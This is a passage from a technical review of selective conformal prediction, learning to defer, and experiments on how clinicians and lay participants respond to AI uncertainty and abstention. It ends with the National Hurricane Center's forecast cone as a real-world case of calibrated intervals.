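The proof applies the same rank argument to accepted cases only. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) shows that these cases remain exchangeable if the selection rule is symmetric, meaning that reordering the calibration and new cases doesn't change which ones it picks. A fixed limit of 30 months meets this condition. A limit that accepts the narrowest 70% of the calibration cases and the new case taken together also meets it, but the software must recompute that limit for every new child. A second variant needs less computation because it reuses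 a limit from the calibration cases alone, but its guarantee holds with high probability instead of exactly. The two variants gave nearly identical results in tests on two classification datasets.

A hospital might send a radiologist the tenth of each week's radiographs with the widest prediction intervals. This rule sets the width limit from the new cases alone, so it doesn't treat calibration cases and new cases symmetrically. For such rules, Bao and colleagues loosen the limit slightly when choosing calibration cases, and prove that the guarantee still holds.

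They also examine a simpler correction, which multiplies the permitted miss rate by the share of cases accepted. If the permitted rate is 10% and the hospital accepts half the children, it calibrates all intervals at 95%. At most 5% of all intervals then miss, so even if every miss fell in the accepted half, at most 10% of the intervals in that half would miss. In the same example, this correction would make the intervals about 22% wider instead of 17%. The difference grows as the hospital accepts fewer cases, and accepting one in ten would require 99% intervals.

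Recalibration can make an interval too wide after the hospital has accepted the case because the interval was narrow. A 30-month interval within the limit becomes 35 months wide after the 17% correction, which may be too wide for the doctor's purpose. In Li and colleagues' batch, a correction of this kind cut the misses to two, but five of the 21 sets became too large to be useful. Their method, SCIP, builds a set within the size limit for every case and scores how likely it is to contain the truth. It then uses the calibration cases to decide how many sets it can report without exceeding the permitted share of misses. In the same batch, SCIP reported 21 useful sets with two misses, while an earlier method that met both requirements reported 12. SCIP also works for intervals with a maximum width.

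All these methods guarantee only an average over accepted cases, so results for one group within those cases can still be poor. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested classifiers on 15 datasets in which one outcome, such as fraud or a component failure, was less common than the other. Their system deferred a case unless its conformal set contained exactly one label. With ordinary calibration, coverage of the rarer outcome fell below 1% in the worst case, because the system gave those cases only the common label, which meant it would not defer them. Calibrating each outcome separately raised coverage of the rarer one by 62 percentage points on average.

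### Training a network to abstain

The selective conformal methods need a rule for accepting cases, and the usefulness of deferral depends on how good that rule is. Rubi and Katz's SelPI learns the rule together with the intervals. It adds two outputs between 0 and 1, called gates, to an IPIV network. The interval gate should be low where the interval is likely to miss, and the value gate should be low where the point estimate is likely to be far off. The software answers only if both gates exceed their thresholds.

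Training uses each gate as a weight on the loss. For gate values gᵢ, the weighted loss is

Σ gᵢ · lossᵢ / Σ gᵢ

If two cases have losses of 4 and 100 and both gates are 1, the weighted loss is 52. Lowering the second gate to 0.1 reduces it to 14/1.1, or about 12.7. The network could reduce the loss further by lowering the gates for nearly every case, so a penalty applies when the average gate value falls below the target acceptance rate.

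Two gates that each accept 85% of cases could reject different cases, so that both accept only 70%. Another penalty applies when the share accepted by both falls below that floor. An extra set of outputs, trained on all cases and unused after training, keeps the network learning from the cases it rejects.

Rubi and Katz tested SelPI on 20 datasets at a nominal level of 95%, training a separate model for each acceptance rate. Eighteen datasets were tabular, with 308 to 582,000 cases each. The other two were the RSNA bone-age radiographs and about 172,000 celebrity photographs, from which the network estimated age.

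When SelPI answered every case, its root-mean-square error on the 18 tabular datasets was a median 4.4% higher than plain IPIV's, and its coverage was 1.3 percentage points lower. But when SelPI answered only about 55% of cases, its error was lower on all 18 datasets than that of IPIV answering every case, by a median of 31%.

The fairer test compares the gates with interval width as ways of selecting estimates from the same network. Rubi and Katz ran this test with a single-gate version and averaged the results over acceptance rates from 30% to 100%. The gate beat width on all 20 datasets, both on the error of the accepted estimates and on the interval score. Rubi and Katz also computed an ideal ranking from the true outcomes. The gate closed a median 59% of the gap between width and this ideal for point errors, and 87% for the interval score.

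The next table shows results for the full two-gate model on six of the tabular datasets at an acceptance rate of about 70%. Interval scores are in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Dataset | Coverage, gates | Coverage, width | Interval score, gates | Interval score, width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond prices | 97.3% | 89.0% | 0.26 | 2.28 |
| New York taxis | 95.8% | 88.7% | 2.98 | 7.20 |
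| Proteins | 94.7% | 86.1% | 2.87 | 5.19 |
| Wine quality | 81.2% | 70.1% | 5.39 | 9.29 |
| Power plant | 93.7% | 92.4% | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| Particulate matter | 94.3% | 93.5% | 2.32 | 2.51 |

Across the 18 tabular datasets, median coverage of the accepted cases was 94.6% using the gates and 88.7% using interval width. The gates accepted intervals that were a median of 9.3% wider, but cut the penalty for misses by 71%. This greatly improved the score because, at a nominal coverage of 95%, each unit by which the truth falls outside the interval counts as much in the score as 40 units of width.

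The two-gate version also had smaller point errors than the single-gate version at the same acceptance rate on all 18 tabular datasets. Adding a gate to a finished network doesn't give the full benefit. A gate trained on a frozen IPIV model led to point errors a median 5.6% larger and did worse on 15 of the 18 datasets.

Rubi and Katz also ranked cases by disagreement within an ensemble of five IPIV networks. They scored each ranking by how much of the gap it closed between ranking by its own network's interval width and the ideal ranking. SelPI's gate beat disagreement on all 20 datasets. For point errors, disagreement did worse than the ensemble's own interval width on 18 of them.

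### Where the gain disappears

The gate closed less than a fifth of the gap for point errors on three datasets: 16% on the power plant, 15% on particulate matter and less than 1% on the celebrity photographs. The noise in these datasets is nearly the same for every case, so there are few bad cases for the gate to filter out. Across all 20 datasets, the gate's benefit had a rank correlation of 0.54 with how strongly interval width and error were related.

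SelectiveNet, an older method that learns to abstain but outputs only a point estimate, is a stronger baseline on point errors. At an acceptance rate of 70%, SelPI had smaller errors on 14 of the 18 tabular datasets, tied on two and lost on two. SelectiveNet used a different underlying network, which may explain part of that lead. On the photographs, SelectiveNet's average error was 1.3 to 1.5 years smaller than SelPI's. A system that doesn't need intervals may therefore do better with SelectiveNet, which is also simpler.

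The bone-age results show how hard it can be to control the number of deferrals. Rubi and Katz set thresholds on validation images to reach a chosen acceptance rate, then applied them to the 200 test radiographs. With a target of 90%, the single-gate model accepted 68%, so a hospital using it would have needed radiologists to read almost one radiograph in three instead of the planned one in ten. With a target of 30%, it accepted none. They attribute these misses to the small test set, but with 200 images, chance would rarely move a rate of 90% by more than about 4 percentage points, so the validation and test images probably differed as well.

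SelPI also has no coverage guarantee. On the wine quality data, the intervals it accepted covered only 81% of outcomes, although they were meant to cover 95%. Rubi and Katz suggest calibrating on the accepted cases. Bao and colleagues' procedure could be calibrated this way, because training fixes the gates and the hospital could fix their thresholds before looking at the calibration set. Rubi and Katz did not check whether SelPI abstains more often for some groups of people than for others.

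### Large errors and interval misses need different signals

The next table shows how well each signal identified the two kinds of failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. An error counts as large here if it is above the median among cases whose interval contained the truth.

| Signal | Interval misses | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Interval width | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| SelPI's interval gate | 0.79 | 0.63 |
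| SelPI's value gate | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble disagreement, estimates | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Ensemble disagreement, bounds | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Interval width was better than either gate at identifying large point errors when the interval contained the true value. The gates' advantage on overall point error must therefore come largely from cases where the interval did not contain it, which can include the worst errors.

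Suppose one child has an interval of [118, 122], an estimate of 120 and a true bone age of 126 months. The interval misses the true age, although the estimate is only 6 months off. Another child has an interval of [90, 150], an estimate of 100 and a true bone age of 140 months. The interval contains the true age, but the estimate is 40 months off. A rule that defers cases with wide intervals would send the second child to a human and keep the model's estimate for the first.

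Large errors in the point estimate are likely where outcomes vary a lot, and a good interval is wide there, so deferring cases with wide intervals helps a doctor who acts on that estimate. A doctor who relies on the bounds needs a signal trained on misses, which are cases where the outcome falls outside the interval. Misses are likely where the interval is too narrow for the spread of outcomes or in the wrong place, and the width doesn't indicate either problem.

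If a signal can predict misses, the hospital could use it to correct the intervals instead of abstaining. It could group calibration cases by the value of the interval gate and calibrate each group separately. Intervals with a low gate value would become wider, so their width would reflect some of the risk that previously only the gate captured. Rubi and Katz did not test this, and it would help only if the wider intervals were still narrow enough to use.

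### Ensemble width and ensemble disagreement

Lawal and colleagues found that an ensemble's interval width tracked its errors fairly well under severe shift. They measured total width, which includes the members' own variance estimates as well as their disagreement. Their finding is therefore compatible with the poor results of Rubi and Katz, who used disagreement alone and also found that the ensemble's total width was usually the better guide to point errors.

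The tests also differed in how closely the test cases resembled the training data. Rubi and Katz split their data at random, so nearly every test case resembled some training cases. In such data, disagreement between ensemble members is often a small part of the uncertainty, as in the girl's case (9.2 out of 73.2), and with five members much of it is chance. Lawal and colleagues tested on cases outside the training conditions, where disagreement can make up most of the interval's width. Their ensemble used mean-variance networks instead of IPIV networks, which may also have affected the result.

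Another test by Rubi and Katz supports this explanation. In each tabular dataset, they found the input variable most closely related to the model's errors and treated the fifth of cases with the highest values of that variable as if they came from new conditions. Abstention in that fifth rose by a median of 4.6 percentage points with width, 13 to 17 with disagreement and 19 with SelPI's gate. Disagreement was therefore more sensitive than width to unusual cases. However, Rubi and Katz chose the variable using the model's errors, and the cases still came from the same dataset, so SelPI's performance under a real change of conditions remains unknown.

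### Deferring when the interval crosses a decision threshold

Conformal prediction can also supply the signal for abstaining. Sokol, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *Conformalized Selective Regression*, argue that earlier work relied mostly on the variance of the outcome and neglected how the particular model contributes to its errors. Their method measures confidence with a conformal score and abstains when confidence is low. The score must vary between cases to rank them, since a constant-width method would give every case the same confidence. Tan, Rangwala and Maddix (2026), in *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing*, also point out that the coverage guarantee applies to all cases together, not to the accepted cases alone.

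Tan and colleagues' system abstains only when the uncertainty could change the decision that follows the prediction. For example, an engineer may only need to know whether a car's drag is above a limit. The system accepts a fast neural network's answer if the whole conformal interval lies on one side of the limit, and runs the slow simulation otherwise. A doctor who starts treatment below 130 months could use the same rule. The girl's interval of [106, 134] crosses the threshold, so a radiologist would read her image. An interval of [60, 120] is more than twice as wide, but every value in it leads to the same decision.

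The rule guarantees a limit on how often wrong decisions go unreviewed. If the interval contains the true value and doesn't cross the threshold, the decision must be right. A wrong decision can therefore go unreviewed only when the interval misses the true value, which happens in at most 10% of all cases for 90% intervals. That total includes deferred cases, so if the software answered only half the cases, up to 20% of its own decisions could be wrong. Actual error rates are usually much lower, because a miss leads to a wrong decision only if the true value is also on the other side of the threshold.

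Tan and colleagues' method, TACR, trains the network to use narrow intervals where they affect the decision. The network outputs an estimate and a scale σ, and calibration later multiplies σ by a factor q. One term of the training loss is an approximation of q times the average of

(1 + 16 · closeness) · σ

where closeness is 1 for a prediction exactly at the threshold and falls towards 0 farther away. A prediction at the threshold thus has 17 times the weight of a distant one. Halving every σ would double q and gain nothing, so the network has to make better predictions or shift width from cases near the threshold to cases far from it.

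The experiments tested the method on six engineering tasks at a nominal 90% level, with the threshold at the 70th percentile of the training outcomes. The table gives the percentage of cases that each method sent to the simulator. The "learned scale" column shows results for the same training without the extra weight near the threshold.

| Task | Constant width | CQR | Ensemble | Learned scale | TACR |
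|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit congestion | 46.4 | 65.9 | 50.5 | 15.3 | 11.6 |
| Flow pressure | 14.8 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 14.1 | 12.7 |
| Wing lift | 19.8 | 19.1 | 28.0 | 9.7 | 7.4 |
| Drag of simple car-like bodies | 31.7 | 27.9 | 29.7 | 25.5 | 25.7 |
| Car drag | 46.4 | 38.3 | 48.6 | 36.4 | 34.7 |
| Stress in beams | 9.4 | 7.8 | 14.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Under every method, less than 3% of cases were decided wrongly without being sent to the simulator. TACR sent 14% to 75% fewer cases to the simulator than constant-width intervals did, but its extra weight near the threshold explains only part of this reduction. On circuit congestion, most of the reduction came with the learned scale, whose training also cut the network's average error by more than two thirds. The extra weight further reduced the number of cases sent by 10% to 24% on four tasks and made no clear difference on the other two.

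The ensemble used the standard deviation across its five networks as the scale for its intervals, and conformal calibration then set their size. On four of the six tasks, the ensemble sent more cases to the simulator than constant-width intervals did. Tan and colleagues trained only one ensemble per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

TACR's intervals are suitable for routing but could mislead a person who reads them. An interval near the threshold may be narrow because the training loss penalised width there, even though the model is no more certain. Average coverage is still 90%, but coverage near the threshold, where the decision is hardest, could be lower. The hospital must also choose the threshold before training. If doctors later adopted a different one, the average coverage guarantee would still hold, but the intervals would have been trained to be narrow near the old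 threshold instead of the new one.

### Modelling the reviewer's errors

A fixed cost threshold treats every review as equally accurate. But radiologists also find some images harder than others, and deferring a case helps little if the radiologist is likely to make the same error as the model. Learning to defer addresses this by training on the errors of both the model and the reviewer.

*Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) allows several reviewers. The loss for a case is the model's error if the model answers, or the reviewer's error plus a base cost if a reviewer answers. Suppose that, for the girl's radiograph, a junior radiologist has an expected squared error of 49 and a base cost of 10, and a senior radiologist has an error of 25 and a base cost of 28. Their totals are 59 and 53, and the model's error is 73.2, so the case should go to the senior radiologist.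 For a child with the same reviewer totals but a model error of 50, the model should answer.

Gradient descent can't minimise this loss directly, for the same reason it can't use QD's raw count of hits and misses. Mao and colleagues replace the abrupt choice with a smooth loss, and prove bounds on how far the result can be from the best deferral policy the chosen kind of network allows. Their one-stage version trains the predictor and the deferral rule together. The two-stage version trains only the rule and leaves an existing predictor unchanged, which would suit a hospital that buys its software and can't retrain it. With one reviewer and a constant cost, the one-stage version reduces to an earlier method for abstention.

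Training the two parts together has an advantage, because a model that will never answer certain cases needn't fit them. De, Okati and colleagues (2019), in *Regression Under Human Assistance*, show this with ridge regression, which fits a linear formula and penalises large coefficients. They choose both the formula and a limited set of training cases to hand over, so as to minimise

human error on the cases handed over + model error and penalty on the rest

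If a few children with a rare disorder pull the fitted line away from everyone else, handing their cases to a human lets the line fit the others better. Finding the best set of cases to hand over is computationally intractable in general, because each possible set has its own best-fitting line. De and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which adds cases to the set one at a time. They prove that its result can't be too far from the best one if human errors are small enough relative to the outcomes and the penalty is large enough. A separate model then learns from the chosen cases which new ones to hand over.

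On data from medical diagnosis and content moderation, the algorithm handed humans the cases on which the model would have made the largest errors. It outperformed several alternatives, including one that first trained the model on all cases. The experiments used a linear model, so the gain may be smaller for a deep network that can fit both the cases handed to humans and the rest.

The deferral rule can also be wrong, especially for unusual cases. In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) apply conformal prediction to the rule so that its output can show uncertainty about whether to defer. They report safer decisions on tasks including image and hate speech classification.

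Whether deferral is worthwhile overall depends on the price of a review. Singh and colleagues compute a break-even price by dividing the reduction in average loss by the share of cases deferred. If sending one child in ten to a radiologist lowers the average squared error from 80 to 72, counting the radiologist's own errors, the break-even price is 8/0.1 = 80 square months per reading. This is an average over all deferred cases. At a price of 70, the policy would be worthwhile overall, but the hospital should still not send a child to the radiologist if the reading would lower the expected squared error by less than 70.

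To learn when a radiologist is likely to be wrong, the hospital needs past cases that have both an ordinary reading and a better reference, such as the average of several experts' readings. The ordinary readings usually come from routine work, and radiologists may read differently once they receive only the cases on which the software abstains.

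## Experiments with people who receive uncertain predictions

The cost rule for deferral assumes that the hospital knows how large a radiologist's error will be on the cases it hands over. That error may depend on how the software presents those cases, and experiments with people can test whether it does.

The experiments use two arrangements. In a hand-over arrangement, the software withholds its answer on selected cases and leaves them to a person. In a display arrangement, the person sees a prediction and its uncertainty for every case and decides how much to rely on the prediction. Results from one may not apply to the other, because people in a hand-over arrangement see mostly difficult cases and may not see the software's estimate.

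### Relying less and deciding better

Many display experiments measure reliance. For numerical predictions, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

(revised estimate − first estimate) / (software's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a radiologist first reads a bone age of 130 months, then sees the software's estimate of 120 and changes the reading to 124. The weight on the software's estimate is 6/10 = 0.6. The change cuts the error from 12 months to 6 if the true bone age is 118 months, but raises it from 2 months to 8 if the true bone age is 132 months. The weight is 0.6 in both cases, so it doesn't measure whether the decision improved. Lower reliance leads to better decisions only if people rely less on the software in the cases where their own judgement is better.

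### How accurate people are on deferred cases

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 198 online participants judged whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 images that an ensemble had deferred because its score fell in a range where it was less reliable than people. The ensemble was right on half of them. What participants were told about the ensemble varied from image to image.

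| Information shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Guessing would give 50%.

In the data used to set the deferral rule, individual volunteers had agreed with the consensus label on 96.1% of images. The experiment used different volunteers, and its 80 images were not typical even of deferred cases, but the gap is very large. A hospital that used routine readings to estimate how often its radiologists err could therefore badly underestimate how often they err on deferred cases, and would then defer too many.

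People also tended to fail on the same images as the model. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 66% of the images it classified correctly and on about 50% of those it got wrong. Handing the second group to people still improved accuracy, because the model was wrong on all of them, but random guessing would have done about as well.

Seeing the prediction alone lowered participants' accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on images where the model was wrong, and raised it by 5.1 points where it was right. This suggests that a radiologist should read a deferred image before seeing the software's estimate. But the predictions in this experiment were no better than chance on average, whereas an uncertain bone-age estimate may still contain useful information.

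Participants' accuracy rose by 3.5 points when they were told that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think participants may have inferred that the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

### When clinicians know that the model abstained

A later experiment with clinicians found a less encouraging response to abstention. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases, drawn from real records, of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to choose diagnoses and treatments. Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. The model gave separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have any combination of the three.

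One randomly chosen group saw every score. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores likely to mislead. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to pick these scores, withholding every wrong one and a few correct ones, so their system was much better at finding errors than a real uncertainty estimate would be. The table covers only the conditions whose scores the system would withhold.

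| Outcome | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without it. Researchers who simulate deferral usually assume that once the AI abstains, people decide as they would without it, but these clinicians apparently did not.

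Some may have taken the abstention as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The scores still on display may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. The second problem would not arise with bone age, because the software has only one number to withhold.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the change when AI was added. The comparison between the two randomly assigned groups is stronger, and their rates of missed treatment were almost equal, at 41% and 42%. Abstaining was therefore no worse in this respect than showing a wrong score, and it avoided many unneeded treatments.

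Abstention raised the rate of missed treatments by 13 percentage points over the unaided rate among the 181 clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. Experience may help people interpret an abstention correctly, but the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession, and the study was too small to test the difference formally.

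### Workload and trust in later advice

Abstaining on some cases can also change how people treat the advice they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 455 online participants who made eight personal finance decisions. Participants always made the final choice, so the study mixed the two arrangements. The AI told one group that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, then withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions. The other group received advice every time. Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions.

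Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance of the later advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The effect of abstention differed statistically significantly between the two groups.

These figures again measure reliance. Each problem had two equally good answers, and the AI sometimes recommended switching from one to the other, which could not improve the decision. An exploratory analysis suggests that the self-rated experts also became more accurate. However, on the two decisions where the first group got no advice, the AI told the comparison group to switch to the other good answer, which may have made confident participants in that group less receptive.

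Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to mental workload. Self-rated experts have to keep comparing the advice with their own firm opinions, and abstention gives them a rest from this. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study of radiologists in which two of three departments stopped using AI results because evaluating them was too burdensome.

Deferral reduces the number of cases a person judges, but makes the average case harder. Bondi and colleagues assume that a person needs about one second for an easy wildlife image and five to ten for a difficult one. At those speeds, deferring only the most difficult tenth of the images would reduce the number to review by 90% but save only about half to two thirds of the time. None of these three experiments varied the number of deferred cases per person, and their sessions lasted around half an hour or less, so they can't show how accurate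 a radiologist would be after a full day of reading only difficult images.

### Numerical estimates shown with a range

Most experiments with numerical predictions use the display arrangement. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) ran two such experiments, each with 80 online participants who estimated house prices. Participants gave a first estimate, saw a simulated AI's prediction interval and could then revise their estimate.

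In the first experiment, half the participants learned that the uncertainty came from variability in prices (aleatoric) and half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge (epistemic). Each person saw 12 houses, with stated uncertainty from 3% to 90%. People relied less on the AI as the interval widened. The stated source made no significant difference, although reliance seemed to fall somewhat faster when the uncertainty was described as epistemic (p = 0.08).

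In the second experiment, everyone saw the total interval for 16 houses, and half also saw separate ratings of the two kinds of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the separate ratings and 0.48 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who saw the ratings, the average weight was 0.88 when both were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. When both were very high, at least half the responses ignored the AI entirely. An exploratory analysis found that people rejected highly uncertain advice more often when they saw the separate ratings.

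Holstein and colleagues did not test whether any of this improved the final estimates. Relying less on wide intervals was sensible in the first experiment because the simulation made the AI's error grow in proportion to the stated uncertainty. It would be less sensible with a model whose interval widths are barely related to its errors, such as the tree-based methods under severe shift. It also helps only if the person's own estimate is better than the AI's, and people also find it hard to estimate the price of a house when that price is unpredictable.

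People also relied less on the AI when their first estimate lay inside its interval. A wider interval contains more possible first estimates, so an uncertain prediction can seem to confirm almost any opinion. A radiologist whose first estimate is 108 months might feel supported by an interval of [106, 134], although the software's estimate is 12 months higher.

*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) compared the two kinds of uncertainty in an experiment where 240 participants predicted health-insurance costs. Showing either kind reduced reliance on the system compared with showing none, and the reduction was larger for aleatoric uncertainty. Participants were also slightly more satisfied with the system and found it more useful. These results do not show whether people predicted costs more accurately.

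A larger reduction for aleatoric uncertainty is the opposite of what a hospital would want, because a radiologist is more likely to improve on the model when the uncertainty is epistemic. Holstein and colleagues found no significant difference in either direction, so displaying the source of uncertainty doesn't reliably lead people to take over the right cases. Their samples were small enough that they could have missed a modest effect.

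Earlier evidence is mixed on whether showing uncertainty lowers reliance. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020) asked 190 people to estimate apartment rents before and after seeing a model's prediction. One group saw only the prediction, while each of four others also saw a graph of the possible rents: a narrow bell curve, a wide one, a lopsided curve or a curve with two peaks. The final estimates of people who saw any of the graphs were on average $49 closer to the model's prediction than those of people who saw none. This happened even with the two-peaked curve, which gave very little probability to the predicted rent.

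Differences in design may explain part of the conflict. McGrath and colleagues showed each person only one type of graph, so someone who saw wide curves never saw a narrow one for comparison. Holstein and colleagues' participants saw many different widths and could tell which predictions were relatively uncertain. This is closer to the situation of a hospital's radiologists, who would also see a range of widths. McGrath and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment on forecasts of hospital bed use, in which more prominent displays of uncertainty made people less willing to follow the forecast.

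### When displayed uncertainty improves decisions

Some display experiments measured accuracy, mostly on tasks where people choose between categories. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) gave 445 people yes-or-no questions about income, credit risk and whether students would pass. Seeing the AI's prediction greatly improved accuracy. Also seeing its uncertainty improved accuracy slightly more, but this gain only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). In a second experiment with 600 people, it made no difference whether the display was a dial or a set of dots, or whether it showed one probability or a range.

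Even with the uncertainty display, only 7 of 148 people in the first experiment were more accurate than the AI. They had the same information as the AI, so they could add little. A radiologist, by contrast, may know a child's medical history, which gives deferral a better chance of improving the result.

*Why not both?* (2025) used a similar income task and found that accuracy improved mainly when the person was unsure and the model was confident. A system that defers to a human would answer those cases itself, so showing people the model's uncertainty may do little for the difficult cases they receive.

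The gain also depends on whether the stated confidence is accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles and could change their answers after seeing a simulated AI's answers and confidence. The AI was right half the time. Its advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence was well calibrated, but by only 2 when it was miscalibrated, because people tended to accept wrong answers given with high confidence and reject correct ones given with low confidence.

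Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" in an unusually strict sense. In their calibrated condition, every high-confidence answer was right and every low-confidence answer was wrong, and in the miscalibrated condition it was the reverse. The experiment therefore compares confidence levels that identify every error with ones that are always misleading. A model that is calibrated in the ordinary sense still gives some wrong answers with high confidence. The two conditions also used different puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty. Still, the result supports Gustafsson and colleagues' concern about models that give wrong predictions with high confidence.

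Experiments with people on conformal prediction have tested sets of possible labels rather than numerical intervals. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), 600 people labelled images with different kinds of help. On images like those in the training data, conformal sets led to lower accuracy than simple lists of the model's top few guesses. People also relied too much on predictions, even poorly calibrated ones. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) concludes more favourably that people can use such sets effectively. A coverage guarantee evidently doesn't determine whether the output helps the person who reads it, and neither result shows how a doctor would use a numerical interval.

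### From online participants to clinicians and engineers

Experiments with lay participants are a reasonable guide to some basic tendencies in experts. Wrong predictions misled both Bondi and colleagues' online participants and Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians. Among the clinicians, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points for physicians and by 18 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training. Medical training may have weakened the effect but did not remove it.

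Online results are a much poorer guide to the size of an effect, or to how professionals will respond to abstention. In the finance experiment, people who considered themselves experts responded differently from the other participants, who were the majority. Averaging over everyone would have hidden the experts' response, which is the most relevant to a hospital. Even these self-described experts were members of the public, not financial advisers.

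In McGrath and colleagues' study, people with a strong background in machine learning changed their estimates most when the curve was narrow, while others showed no clear pattern. Engineers who work with simulations might also pay more attention to the curve's width than the public does, but only 52 participants had a strong machine learning background, and they were spread over five conditions. Bondi and colleagues also gave their test to two experts on the wildlife images. Both did better when told that the model had deferred, though seeing its prediction affected them differently than it affected the public.

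Online participants also risk little by being wrong. Holstein and colleagues paid a bonus of $1.30 to the best tenth of participants, while a doctor's error can harm a child. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians risked little too, since they were responding to case descriptions rather than treating patients. Higher stakes might make doctors check uncertain estimates more carefully, or make them more reluctant to overrule the software.

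Estimating bone age is one of the few numerical tasks that have been studied in routine clinical work. Ridley (2021), in *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs*, reports on a randomised trial at six centres, where radiologists could accept or change the software's reading. The software made them faster and more accurate overall, but the results varied between centres. The trial did not test a system that answers some cases alone and defers the others.

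## Evidence and rules from systems in use

Hurricane forecasting is one of the most realistic tests of prediction intervals. During a hurricane, forecasters publish a new prediction of its path every six hours, with a stated uncertainty, and within five days they know how far off each one was.

### A forecast cone sized from past errors

The US National Hurricane Center predicts where a storm's centre will be at set times up to 120 hours ahead. Its maps show the predicted track inside a cone that widens with time. According to the Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, the cone is the area swept out by circles around the predicted positions. Each circle's radius is the distance within which two-thirds of the Center's track errors at that lead time fell over the previous five years.

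This is nearly split conformal prediction with a constant width. The error is a distance on a map, past forecasts serve as the calibration set, and α is one third. Unlike split conformal prediction, the Center doesn't add one to the number of cases, but doing so for the 531 five-day Atlantic forecasts of 2020 to 2024 would only mean taking the 355th smallest error instead of the 354th. Forecasters made all of these predictions before the outcome was known, so the errors aren't too small the way errors on training cases are.

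The important difference is that past and future forecasts aren't exchangeable. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecast Verification Report* that Atlantic errors at 24 to 72 hours fell by about 75% over the past couple of decades. When forecasts keep improving, old errors make the circles too wide. Using a five-year window limits this problem, much as weighting recent cases more heavily does in Barber and colleagues' method, but it leaves fewer storms for calibration. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors, so 531 forecasts contain much less information than forecasts for 531 separate storms would.

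The table gives Atlantic figures in nautical miles (one is 1.85 km).

| Hours ahead | Mean error, 2020–24 | Circle radius, 2025 | Mean error, 2025 | Circle radius, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 34 | 39 | 33 | 39 |
| 48 | 59 | 67 | 53 | 62 |
| 72 | 90 | 100 | 85 | 95 |
| 96 | 129 | 142 | 111 | 134 |
| 120 | 185 | 213 | 162 | 200 |

Track errors in 2025 were below the earlier average at every lead time, so the circles probably contained more than two-thirds of the positions. The share was probably higher in the eastern North Pacific, where the mean five-day error was 100 nautical miles and the circle's radius was 146. If errors there followed the same bell curve in every direction, the circle would have contained about 80% of positions. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) states that Atlantic track errors in 2024 set record lows at every lead time.

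Using the same circles for every storm also causes the uneven coverage described earlier for easy and difficult children. The Center's errors are smaller for storms that are initially stronger, so the circles must cover strong hurricanes more often than weak storms. Forecasts are also more accurate while US coastal watches and warnings are in force, which Cangialosi and colleagues attribute to extra observations, such as those from aircraft. The cone is therefore probably wider than two-thirds coverage requires when a storm threatens the US coast.

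A circle centred on the forecast also cannot correct a bias. In 2025 the five-day Atlantic forecasts were, on average, 120 nautical miles east-northeast of where the storms went, compared with an average offset of 11 nautical miles over the previous five years. The 2025 average comes from only 64 forecasts of a few storms, so the larger offset may have been due to chance.

The two-thirds figure applies to each circle separately, not to a storm's whole path. The National Hurricane Center notes that checking whether the whole path stays inside the cone ignores most timing errors. A storm that moves in the forecast direction but much more slowly than forecast can stay inside the cone even if it is outside the circle for each hour.

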